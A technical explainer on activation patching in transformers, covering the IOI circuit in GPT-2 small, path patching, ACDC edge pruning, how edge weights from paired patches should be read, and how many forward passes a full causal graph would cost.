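# Finding causal graphs inside neural networks with activation patching: what it costs and how the edges are checked

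## What is activation patching, and why draw a graph from it?

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a particular behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input and saves its activations, the intermediate values it computes. The researcher then runs it on a second, slightly different input, overwrites one activation with the saved value, and measures how much the output changes. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how trained networks compute their answers. It is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) traces the popularity of such interventions to 2020, when Jesse Vig and colleagues scored individual neurons and attention heads by causal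 importance.

Each patch gives one number about one part of the network. Many researchers want a graph whose nodes are the parts and whose arrows show which parts affect which others. Drawing it by experiment means testing pairs of parts, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of parts, so in practice people estimate most arrows from measurements that take less computation. The open questions about the method mostly concern what these estimates miss and how to check an arrow that nobody tested directly.

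### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps at each token position and that every layer adds to.

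Each layer holds several attention heads and one MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron). An attention head reads the residual stream at its own position and at earlier ones, weights those positions, and adds a mixture of what it finds there to the stream at its own position. Heads therefore move information between tokens. An MLP layer works on one position at a time: it reads the stream there and adds back a non-linear transformation of it. Writing $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$, and leaving out a normalisation step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the update as

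$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The residual stream at any point is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the heads and MLP layers so far. The input to a head in layer 9 therefore still includes what a head in layer 2 added, so in principle every earlier component can directly affect every later one.

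After the last layer, a linear map turns the stream into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows that the logits are also a sum of contributions from individual components, because the map is linear.

From here on, a "component" is whatever a researcher treats as one node, which may be an attention head, an MLP layer, or the residual stream at one layer and token position. The residual stream is a coarse component because patching it replaces everything earlier layers have added at that position.

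### One patch, step by step

The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The model is tiny by present standards, but researchers have studied its internals more thoroughly than those of almost any other language model. The task is to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the most plausible wrong answer is "John", the subject. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences of this kind. The model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, with a mean difference of 3.56. In a single sentence, a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

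Patching needs a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, a close match that breaks it. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, corrupt IOI sentences by changing the second mention of the subject to the other name. The running example becomes "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", and the right answer flips to "John". The experiment then takes three runs of the model:

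1. Run the clean prompt and store the activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with its stored clean value. Let everything after that component recompute as usual, and record the output.

With invented but plausible logits, the result might look like this:

| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Difference |
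|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Corrupted | 12.5 | 16.0 | −3.5 |
| Corrupted, one head patched | 13.6 | 15.4 | −1.8 |

The patch effect is the change between the last two rows, here 1.7. In the notation of Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri (2026), in *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability*, slightly simplified, the effect of component $u$ is

$$E_u = O(x^{\mathrm{crp}};\, u) - O(x^{\mathrm{crp}}),$$

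where $O$ is the chosen output score, $x^{\mathrm{crp}}$ the corrupted prompt, and the first term the score after $u$ receives its clean value. Zhang and Nanda divide by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. The head in the table scores 1.7 / 7.0, or about 0.24. Researchers average such effects over many prompt pairs and repeat the third run for every component of interest.

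The same procedure works for any behaviour with a matched pair of prompts. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, uses "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If patching an activation from the first prompt into the second makes the model answer "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the answer on the second prompt.

The result of a patching experiment depends partly on which output score is used. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust the logit difference most, because it cancels anything that raises both names' logits equally and is close to additive across components. Probabilities are not, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting value. The logit difference can still mislead. "John" leads on the corrupted prompt, so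 a patch that merely damages the model tends to lower John's logit, which can look like a partial recovery of "Mary". Looking at the two logits separately exposes this.

The choice of corrupted prompt also matters, because patching only finds components that handle the difference between the two prompts. Changing "Mary and John ... John" to "Mary and John ... Mary" changes both the answer and its position in the sentence. Changing it to "John and Mary ... Mary" changes the answer but keeps it in first place, so patching no longer finds components that track only position. Using a third name, as in "Mary and John ... Alice", removes the repeated name, so patching finds components that respond to the repetition.

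This selectivity is the main reason to prefer patching to ablation, which overwrites an activation with zeros or with its average over many prompts. Zeroing a head in the running example removes everything the head contributes, including whatever it does for English grammar.

### Denoising and noising

The three runs above put clean values into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts corrupted values into a clean run and tests whether the behaviour needs the original activation. The two tests often give different results.

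Suppose a component C responds only if both A and B carry the right information. Denoising A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted, while noising either one breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of the two, denoising either restores the behaviour, and noising just one has no effect because the other is enough. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss both A and B or neither, depending on a structure they don't yet know.

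Denoising also favours late components. A head's stored clean activation already reflects the clean values of everything before it. Restoring one head near the output can therefore bring back "Mary" even though all the earlier heads it normally depends on are still corrupted.

### What the IOI circuit contains

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers believe produces a behaviour. Wang and colleagues found one for IOI by working backwards from the logits, first identifying the heads that affect the output directly, then the heads that affect those, and so on. The circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, which together find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. The labels in the table give the layer and then the head, both counted from zero.

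| Group | Heads | Role in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", store information about the "John" just before it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and mark the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and mark the repetition by that route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", pick up the mark and turn the name movers away from "John" |
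| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend like name movers, but lower the score of the name |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Supply the name when the name movers are out of action |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for subject. The circuit includes only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers running throughout, but GPT-2 small cannot do the task if every MLP layer after the first is missing, so the circuit describes only part of the mechanism.

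### Why a list of components is not a graph

Suppose a researcher patches all 144 heads one at a time, and heads 8.6 and 9.9 both have large effects. Several mechanisms would produce that result. Head 8.6 might feed 9.9, which then writes the answer. Both heads might write to the output independently. Or 9.9 might write the answer while also reading from 8.6 and boosting or damping what 8.6 has already written. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that mediation (A acts through B) and amplification (A acts directly, and B adjusts the result) look identical when a researcher patches whole components. This is because the third run recomputes everything downstream of the patch, so the patch effect combines every route from that component to the output.

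Wang and colleagues answered this question for these heads by patching only what the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers' queries, which determine where a head attends. Corrupting that route made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". This is evidence for an arrow from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, which ranking heads by patch effect can't provide.

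A list also doesn't show when one component can substitute for another, or when a component's score depends on the state of the others. For example, backup name movers look unimportant until the name movers fail, though *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that such compensating heads respond to the main signal all along. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) showed on this same circuit that a single patch effect includes interaction effects.

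The list may also be incomplete. Zhang and Nanda patched the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time and counted any head whose effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. They found three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers, the heads that write the answer. They concluded that recovering the full circuit had taken both patching along specific paths and a lot of manual inspection.

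### Known wiring, unknown graph

Researchers search for a causal graph inside a transformer even though its wiring is already known. The equations above show exactly which component can read from which, the weights are available, and a researcher can set any activation to any value. Mueller and colleagues treat the network's computation graph as a complete and correct causal graph, but it is too large to interpret directly. It also includes every connection that could carry information, whether or not that connection affects the behaviour being studied.

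Finding the graph therefore means deleting edges. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, represented GPT-2 small as a graph of about 32,000 edges. Their algorithm removed an edge if corrupting it barely changed the output. On a task where the model must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, 68 edges remained, all of which earlier researchers had already identified by hand. The other edges still exist in the network, but they contributed too little on those prompts, by that score and at that threshold, to be kept in the graph.

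What remains after the deletion depends on the trained weights as well as the architecture. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) copied heads' activations at the last token from one IOI prompt into another. They looked for the smallest set of heads that switches the model to the first prompt's answer more than 90% of the time. In GPT-2 small, that set has three of the 144 heads. In each of five models with the same architecture, trained by one recipe from different random seeds, it has two, and only one pair works. These sets are far smaller than the 26-head circuit, presumably because a late head's activation already includes the effects of earlier heads. All six models get the task right at least 98.9% of the time.

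The spread was wider across ten training runs of Pythia-160m, another small language model. One head carried the answer in two runs, two heads did in four runs, and three heads did in three runs. In the remaining run, the smallest set the search found had five heads. He and colleagues counted heads rather than edges, but their results strongly suggest that networks with the same architecture and nearly identical accuracy can need different graphs.

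## What does an edge mean, and how is it measured?

Researchers may draw an edge from head 8.6 to head 9.9 to show any of three findings. The first is a direct connection, where 9.9 reads something 8.6 has written to the residual stream and the model's answer depends on it. The second is a joint effect, where patching both heads at once changes the answer by more or less than expected from patching each separately. The third is only a statistical association, where patching 9.9 tends to have a large effect on the same sentences where patching 8.6 does. The same pair of heads can have a strong edge of one kind and no edge of another.

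### Patching a single connection

Edge patching measures a direct connection. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can change one term of it for a single reader. To test the connection from $u$ to $v$ in a clean run, the researcher replaces the output of $u$ with its corrupted value in the input to $v$ and nowhere else. Component $v$ recomputes, its new output passes on to later layers as usual, and every other component still receives the clean output of $u$. Barez and colleagues write the score of an edge $e_{uv}$ on input $x$ as

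$$s_{uv}(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x;\, e_{uv} \leftarrow \text{corrupted})),$$

where $f$ is the model and $M$ the output score. In the running example, the researcher would corrupt what 8.6 sends to 9.9 but leave intact what 8.6 sends to 10.0 and to the logits. If "Mary" then loses part of its lead over "John", 9.9 was using the output of 8.6.

Wang and colleagues introduced a version of this technique, which they called path patching, to find the IOI circuit. It has a sender head and one or more receivers, and goes as follows:

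1. Run the model on an IOI sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, and store both sets of activations.
2. Run the IOI sentence again, giving the sender its output from the other sentence. Hold every other attention head at its stored output, but let the MLP layers recompute. Record the query, key or value that the receiver would now compute.
3. Run the IOI sentence a last time with the recorded value in the receiver. Let everything after it recompute, and compare the logit difference with the original.

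Holding the other heads fixed blocks every route to the receiver that passes through another head, but leaves routes through MLP layers open. If head 8.6 changes the output of the MLP layer that follows it, and that output changes the query of head 9.9, this procedure counts the whole route as a direct effect of 8.6 on 9.9. Conmy and colleagues treat MLP layers as nodes, so the same route is two edges in their graph. Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which components are nodes, so two correct graphs of the same model can have different edges.

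The list can also be too coarse. A head has three inputs. The query and the keys determine where it attends, and the values determine what it copies. An arrow between two heads can refer to any of these. Wang and colleagues first traced which heads feed the values of the S-inhibition heads. When they repeated the experiment on the keys, they found three more contributors, heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9. Combining token positions causes the same problem. Conmy and colleagues studied a small model that completes Python documentation, in which one head does two jobs at two positions. Their graph had one node per head for all positions, so it couldn't separate the two jobs.

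Freezing also has a drawback, because some heads react to changes in other heads and path patching suppresses those reactions by design. Wang and colleagues noticed that the later backup and negative name movers depend on earlier heads of the same kinds. To measure the full effect of changing the S-inhibition heads' output, they patched the whole heads and let everything downstream respond.

### From one edge to a set of paths

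An edge between neighbours is the shortest case of a path. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the technique to any set of paths from input to output. They explain it with a network of two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to a running total:

$$y = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x.$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each route through the network. Giving each appearance its own label makes the routes separate:

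$$y = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

A researcher tests whether $f_1$ uses the output of $f_0$ by setting $x_3$ to the corrupted input and the other three to the clean one. If $y$ stays the same, that route doesn't matter on this pair of inputs, even though it exists in the network's wiring. Setting both $x_3$ and $x_1$ to the corrupted input would be ordinary activation patching of $f_0$, which tests its two routes together.

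A hypothesis in this framework is a list of paths that matter. All the remaining paths receive the corrupted input together, and the average change in the output is the part the hypothesis fails to explain. Comparing it with the change when every path receives the corrupted input gives a score:

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{change with only the unlisted paths corrupted}}{\text{change with all paths corrupted}}.$$

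Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the score to test a standard account of induction, the tendency of language models to continue a repeated sequence. Given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 predicts "athan". In the standard account, a head in an early layer marks each token with the one before it. A later induction head uses those marks as keys to find where the current token last appeared, and copies what came next. In a two-layer model without MLP layers, the connections in this account explained 28.2% of what the two induction heads contributed to the model's predictions.

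The missing part ran through other heads in the first layer, some of which combined several recent tokens. One of the induction heads also seemed to raise the odds of any word that had already appeared, whether or not it continued a sequence. Adding paths for all of this brought the share explained by the hypothesis to 73.5%. The original arrows were real connections, but a diagram of them alone would have described the model poorly.

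The proportion explained applies to the listed paths as a set and doesn't show that the list includes every real path. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among identical voters. Any list that includes most of the voters explains everything, so the rest appear not to matter. Paths can also cancel each other. If $f_0(x)$ is close to $-x$ on the prompts tested, then corrupting either the path through $f_0$ or the path around it changes the output, but corrupting both changes almost nothing. A researcher will therefore draw two strong edges if they test the paths separately but none if they test them together.

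What an edge means also depends on the corrupted prompt, as it does for whole components. The same researchers tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which it completes with a number 88.1% of the time. Running head 5.6 on a noisy version of the prompt lowered that to 82.5%, while giving the head its activation from a prompt with a different number lowered it only to 88.0%. They suspect that the head detects the presence of a number, regardless of which number it is. An edge from this head would appear in a graph made with noise but not in one made by swapping numbers.

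### How ACDC searches for edges

Testing hypotheses about paths requires someone to propose them. The algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts from the full graph and removes edges until the rest seem necessary. A researcher supplies clean prompts, matching corrupted prompts, a list of nodes and a threshold $\tau$. The algorithm then proceeds in this way:

1. Sort the nodes from the output back to the input, and call the current graph $H$. At the start $H$ contains every edge.
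2. Take the first node $v$ in this order and one of its incoming edges, $w \to v$. Replace what $w$ sends to $v$ with its corrupted value. Keep every edge removed so far at its corrupted value too.
3. Measure how far the output has moved from that of the intact model. If the distance has grown by less than $\tau$, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Repeat for the other edges into $v$, then go on to the next node, until none remain.

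The distance is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they differ. With $G$ for the intact model, the rule for removing an edge is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus \{w \to v\}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau.$$

Because the algorithm works backwards from the output towards the input, it doesn't keep dead ends. Once a node has lost all its outgoing edges, nothing that enters it can reach the output, so every edge into it adds zero to the divergence and fails the test.

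An edge in an ACDC graph means that removing that connection, after all the earlier removals, changed the output by at least $\tau$. This is a narrower meaning than that of an edge-patching score, which is measured on the intact model. The order of testing can therefore decide which edges survive. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer in which two heads each output 1 and an MLP layer computes OR, as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The algorithm removed the first edge it tested, because the other head was enough to keep the output at 1, and then had to keep the second. Both connections existed in the network, but the graph included only the one tested second. If the MLP layer had computed AND, removing either edge would have changed the output, so both would have survived.

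The meaning of an edge also depends on the choice of distance. When Conmy and colleagues scored IOI by logit difference instead of KL divergence, ACDC did not recover the negative name movers at any threshold. Cutting these heads improves the logit difference, and ACDC removes an edge when doing so improves the score. KL divergence counts any change from the intact model's output, including an improvement. Even with KL divergence, ACDC found the negative name movers only at very low thresholds. One such run kept 443 of 32,923 edges and included several heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported.

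### What two patches at once can show

Paired patching approaches the question differently. Instead of isolating the connection between two components, a researcher patches both in the same forward pass and looks at the output. Let $E_{u,v}$ be the effect of patching $u$ and $v$ together, in the same notation as the single effect $E_u$. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri define the weight of a "direct-influence" edge from $u$ to a later component $v$ as

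$$w(u \to v) = \text{average over prompts of } \left(E_{u,v} - E_u\right).$$

They describe a large positive weight as a sign that $v$ mediates part of the effect of $u$, meaning that this part reaches the output through $v$. Two other differences use the same three measurements. The first, $E_{u,v} - E_v$, subtracts the later component's effect instead. The second, the interaction $E_{u,v} - E_u - E_v$, is zero when the joint effect is the sum of the separate ones.

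The table shows five simple structures under denoising, with effects scaled so that 1 is full recovery. In the last three rows, $u$ and $v$ are not connected to each other.

| Structure | $E_u$ | $E_v$ | $E_{u,v}$ | $E_{u,v} - E_u$ | $E_{u,v} - E_v$ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect chain: $u \to v \to$ output | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Partial chain: some of the effect of $u$ bypasses $v$ | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
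| Independent, effects add up | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Independent, both needed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent, either suffices | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The direct-influence weight is 0 for a perfect chain, the clearest case of mediation. Restoring $u$ lets $v$ recompute to its clean value, so overwriting $v$ with that value adds nothing. The weight is 0.5 for two components that exchange no information, and it is largest for an unconnected pair when the model needs both. These values contradict the description of the weight as mediation.

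Some algebra shows what the weight does measure. Let every component have the value 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean prompt. Suppose $v$ takes a share $a$ of its value from $u$ and the rest from another component $z$. Suppose also that the output $O$ takes a share $c$ straight from $u$ and the rest from $v$:

$$v = a\,u + (1-a)\,z, \qquad O = c\,u + (1-c)\,v.$$

Patching $u$ restores its direct share plus whatever it passes on through $v$, so $E_u = c + (1-c)a$. Patching $v$ gives $E_v = 1-c$, and patching both gives 1. The three differences are then

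$$E_{u,v} - E_u = (1-c)(1-a),$$
$$E_{u,v} - E_v = c,$$
$$E_{u,v} - E_u - E_v = -(1-c)\,a.$$

The effect of $u$ through $v$ is $(1-c)a$. The direct-influence weight is the rest of $v$'s effect, which comes from sources other than $u$. Strengthening the link from $u$ to $v$ raises $a$ and lowers the weight. For example, if $v$ feeds the output alone and takes 60% of its value from $u$, the weight is 0.4, and cutting the link raises it to 1.

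Subtracting $E_v$ instead gives $c$, the part of the effect of $u$ that bypasses $v$, which is the complement of mediation. In the partial chain, $u$ restores the answer completely and $v$ restores 0.7 of it, so 0.3 must reach the output by another route. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri use this second subtraction when they test candidate edges with paired patching, and they also call it mediation. On their measure, a perfect chain would score near zero.

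In this linear model, the mediated effect equals the interaction with its sign reversed. The interaction is not a reliable edge weight in nonlinear models, because it is −1 both for the perfect chain and for the unconnected pair in which either component suffices.

### Telling a chain from a redundant pair

The perfect chain and the redundant pair have the same values in every column of the table, so no formula that combines $E_u$, $E_v$ and $E_{u,v}$ can distinguish them. The backup name movers show that such redundancy occurs in real models. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

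In simple cases, noising can distinguish a chain from a redundant pair, because corrupting $u$ alone breaks the chain but not the pair, which behaves like the OR circuits of Heimersheim and Nanda. A third component can remove this difference. Suppose the model answers correctly whenever $u + v - w \geq 1$, where $w$ works against the right answer on clean prompts, as the negative name movers do. In the corrupted run all three are 0, so restoring either $u$ or $v$ makes the answer correct. In the clean run all three are 1, so corrupting either $u$ or $v$ makes the answer wrong. Patching $u$, $v$ or both therefore has an effect of 1 whether we restore or corrupt them, just as in a chain, although $u$ and $v$ are not connected.

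The way out is to look at $v$ itself. Activation influence is the change in the activation of a later component when a researcher patches an earlier one. With $h_v$ for the activation of $v$, one simple way to compute it is

$$I(u \to v) = \frac{\lVert h_v(x^{\mathrm{crp}};\, u) - h_v(x^{\mathrm{crp}}) \rVert}{\lVert h_v(x^{\mathrm{cln}}) - h_v(x^{\mathrm{crp}}) \rVert},$$

where $x^{\mathrm{cln}}$ is the clean prompt and the numerator compares the corrupted run with and without the patch to $u$. The score is 0 if $v$ doesn't respond, and 1 if it moves as far as it would between the corrupted and clean prompts. Edge patching also separates the two cases, since it sends the clean value of $u$ to $v$ and nowhere else.

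| Structure | Activation influence of $u$ on $v$ | Effect of patching only the edge $u \to v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect chain | 1 | 1 |
| Partial chain | 1 | 0.7 |
| Independent, effects add up | 0 | 0 |
| Independent, both needed | 0 | 0 |
| Independent, either suffices | 0 | 0 |

The two measurements differ in the partial chain. Patching $u$ restores $v$ completely, so the activation influence is 1, but only 0.7 of the answer depends on that route. Activation influence can be high when the output doesn't depend on $v$ at all, because a component may change in ways that don't affect anything later. Activation influence also includes routes from $u$ to $v$ through other components, which edge patching excludes.

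High influence can also be trivial. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri use activation influence to check candidate edges between nodes, where each node is the residual stream at one layer and token position. The stream is a running total, so patching it at layer 5 almost always changes it at layer 6 of the same position, whatever the task. An edge between two positions is more informative, because some attention head must have moved information from one to the other.

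A researcher can measure the mediated effect itself by passing on $v$'s response to $u$. They patch $u$ in a corrupted run, save the activation that $v$ then computes, and insert only that activation into a fresh corrupted run. Any change in the output must have come from $u$ through $v$. In the linear model above, the result is $(1-c)a$, the correct value, and it is zero for every unconnected pair. This is the natural indirect effect from Judea Pearl's theory of causation, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use to interpret patching. It includes all routes from $u$ to $v$, so an arrow based on it can mean that $u$ acts through $v$, but not that $u$ connects directly to $v$.

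Attribution graphs, a newer kind of circuit diagram, also score an edge by its effect on the receiving node. Barez and colleagues describe the Circuit Tracer method of Ameisen and colleagues (2025), which first replaces a model's MLP layers with an approximation built from many sparse features, each active on only a few inputs. An edge is the amount one feature adds directly to another's input on a single prompt, with attention patterns held fixed and routes through other features excluded. The method needs no corrupted prompt, but its edges can carry information that would be the same on any similar sentence, such as grammar. Patching between matched prompts would cancel that information out.

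### Edges that are only associations

For the third kind of edge, Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri patch each component separately on many prompts, with no experiments on pairs, and connect two components whose effects rise and fall together. They call the correlation co-influence, and they also use partial correlation, which removes what the other components' effects can explain linearly. The arrow's direction comes from the architecture rather than the measurements, and always runs from the earlier layer to the later one or, within a layer, from the earlier token to the later one.

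An edge based on correlated patch effects can link two components that aren't connected. For example, two name movers that both read from the S-inhibition heads may have larger effects on the same sentences, even if neither reads from the other. Correlation can also miss a real connection, because it depends on variation. If a chain works perfectly on every prompt, both patch effects are always 1, so no correlation can be computed.

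## How many interventions would a complete graph need?

The amount of computation a graph needs depends on what its edges mean. The simplest way to measure it is to count forward passes (runs of the model on one prompt), because every new patch needs a new run. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri patched the residual stream of GPT-2 small at each layer and token. With 12 layers and a ten-token prompt, that makes 120 nodes. Measuring each node's patch effect takes 120 passes per prompt, or 12,000 for 100 prompts. The counts below leave out the clean and corrupted runs because they add only two passes per prompt.

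A graph of activation influence needs only one patched forward pass per node, even though its edges connect pairs of nodes. When a researcher patches a node, the same pass recomputes all later nodes, so saving their activations gives every edge out of the patched node.

Joint effects are different, because the output score is a single number and each pair needs its own run. The number of pairs is

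$$\binom{120}{2} = \frac{120 \times 119}{2} = 7{,}140,$$

which makes 714,000 passes for 100 prompts. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri consider this feasible with careful caching of activations, but they left the full graph for later work.

The model's architecture rules out about half of these pairs as causal edges. One node can affect another only if the second is in a later layer and at the same token position or a later one. There are 66 pairs of layers and 55 permitted pairs of positions, so 3,630 edges are possible. A graph of mediated effects needs paired measurements only for these 3,630 pairs. A graph of interactions still needs all 7,140, since two nodes can have a joint effect without being connected.

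### Counting direct connections

For direct connections, the nodes are usually attention heads and MLP layers, with all token positions combined. Edge patching then takes one pass per edge, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes, so the cost is the number of edges. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, derives that number for GPT-2 small by going through the layers in order:

1. Number the layers from 0 to 11. Each earlier layer has 12 heads and one MLP layer, and the token's initial vector is one more sender. The heads in layer $b$ can therefore read from $1 + 13b$ senders.
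2. Each of the 12 heads has separate query, key and value inputs, which makes 36 inputs per layer. Over all layers, the edges into heads number $36 \times (12 + 13 \times 66) = 31{,}320$.
3. The MLP layer in layer $b$ also reads from the 12 heads beside it, so it has $13 + 13b$ senders. Over all layers, that makes $13 \times 78 = 1{,}014$ edges.
4. The output reads from everything, which adds $1 + 13 \times 12 = 157$ edges.

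The total is 32,491, but Conmy and colleagues give 32,923 for the same model. The difference of 432 is three for each of the 144 heads, presumably because their software also counts the links between a head and its own three inputs.

For a model with $L$ layers, $H$ query heads per layer and $S$ attention inputs per layer, the same steps give

$$S\left(L + (H+1)\frac{L(L-1)}{2}\right) + (H+1)\frac{L(L+1)}{2} + 1 + (H+1)L.$$

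Many newer models let several query heads share one key head and one value head. Llama-3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with 32 query heads, 8 key heads and 8 value heads, so each layer has $32 + 8 + 8 = 48$ attention inputs. The three terms are then $48 \times 16{,}400 = 787{,}200$ edges into heads, 17,424 into MLP layers and 1,057 into the output, for a total of 805,681. This is 25 times as many edges as GPT-2 small has, in a model with 2.7 times as many layers.

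| Measurement | Passes per prompt | Passes for 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Patch effects of 120 residual-stream nodes | 120 | 12,000 |
| Activation influence among those nodes | 120 | 12,000 |
| Joint effects of all pairs of those nodes | 7,140 | 714,000 |
| Direct connections, GPT-2 small | 32,491 | 3,249,100 |
| Direct connections, 32-layer model | 805,681 | 80,568,100 |

Published edge counts are hard to compare because researchers divide attention layers differently. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) counts 2,041 edges in GPT-2 small because its graph has separate heads as senders but a single input for each attention layer. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) counts 386,713 edges in the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B. The formula gives that number only if every query head has its own key and value inputs, even where the model shares them. The table applies each convention to both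 models.

| How the graph treats attention | GPT-2 small | 32-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Each attention layer is one node | 325 | 2,145 |
| Heads send separately, each layer has one input | 2,041 | 34,881 |
| Each head has one input | 11,611 | 543,281 |
| Separate query, key and value inputs | 32,491 | 805,681 |
| The same, but no sharing of keys and values | 32,491 | 1,592,881 |

Choosing a coarser graph can thus cut the number of interventions a hundredfold, but that graph doesn't show which head receives a signal or through which input.

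### What multiplies the cost

Longer prompts add nodes. Doubling the prompt to 20 tokens gives 240 residual-stream nodes and 28,680 pairs, four times as many pairs. At 1,000 tokens there are 12,000 nodes and about 72 million pairs, and each pass also takes longer. Counting the attention and MLP outputs at each position as nodes too triples the number of nodes and multiplies the number of pairs by about nine.

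Splitting direct connections by position multiplies their number by at least the prompt length. A head reads keys and values from every position up to its own, so in a ten-token prompt each key or value edge has 55 versions, one for each pair of source and destination positions. A graph of GPT-2 small that separates all of these has about 1.26 million edges. Conmy and colleagues kept the positions together in their docstring experiment because splitting them would have made the runs much slower.

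Using finer units increases the number of interventions even more. The MLP layers of GPT-2 small contain 36,864 neurons, which form about 679 million pairs. Many researchers prefer sparse features, learned by a second network such as a sparse autoencoder, and a model can have far more of these than neurons. With that many features, even patching them one at a time, rather than in pairs, is slow. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that ablating features one at a time over 2,000 prompts took roughly 200 hours on an Nvidia A40 graphics processor (GPU), or six minutes per prompt. Gradient scores for the same features took about 24 hours.

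Each additional kind of corrupted prompt requires repeating the whole experiment. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri used three kinds for IOI, so their full pair graph would take 2.1 million passes instead of 714,000. Testing in both directions, by denoising and by noising, doubles the total.

Larger groups make a truly complete account impossible. The 120 nodes form 280,840 groups of three, 8.2 million groups of four, and $2^{120}$ (about $10^{36}$) subsets in all. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) reports the same exponential growth in the number of interventions needed to score every set of heads in models with 144, 448 and 1,024 heads.

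Restricting the search to a known circuit helps only if the circuit is tiny. Senthil Kumar points out that 13 edges have 78 pairs and 8,192 subsets, while 400 edges have $2^{400}$ subsets. Wang and colleagues had to sample subsets of their 26-head IOI circuit because there are 67 million of them. Finding the smallest circuit that preserves a behaviour is hard for the same reason, and Sun (2025) describes it as a known intractable problem in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*.

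### What engineering can save

The easiest way to reduce computation is to store activations instead of recomputing them. Wu and Barez count two passes per edge, one with the patch and one without. The pass without the patch is the same for every edge, so storing its result roughly halves the number of passes. Conmy and colleagues likewise run the corrupted prompts once at the start and keep all the activations.

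A patch also leaves everything before it unchanged, so each pass can restart from the patched layer. This saves more than half the work, because more edges lead into later layers, where fewer layers remain to recompute. For edges into heads in GPT-2 small, a pass recomputes an average of 4.4 of the 12 layers. In deeper models the average approaches one third of the layers, so restarting makes edge patching at most about three times faster.

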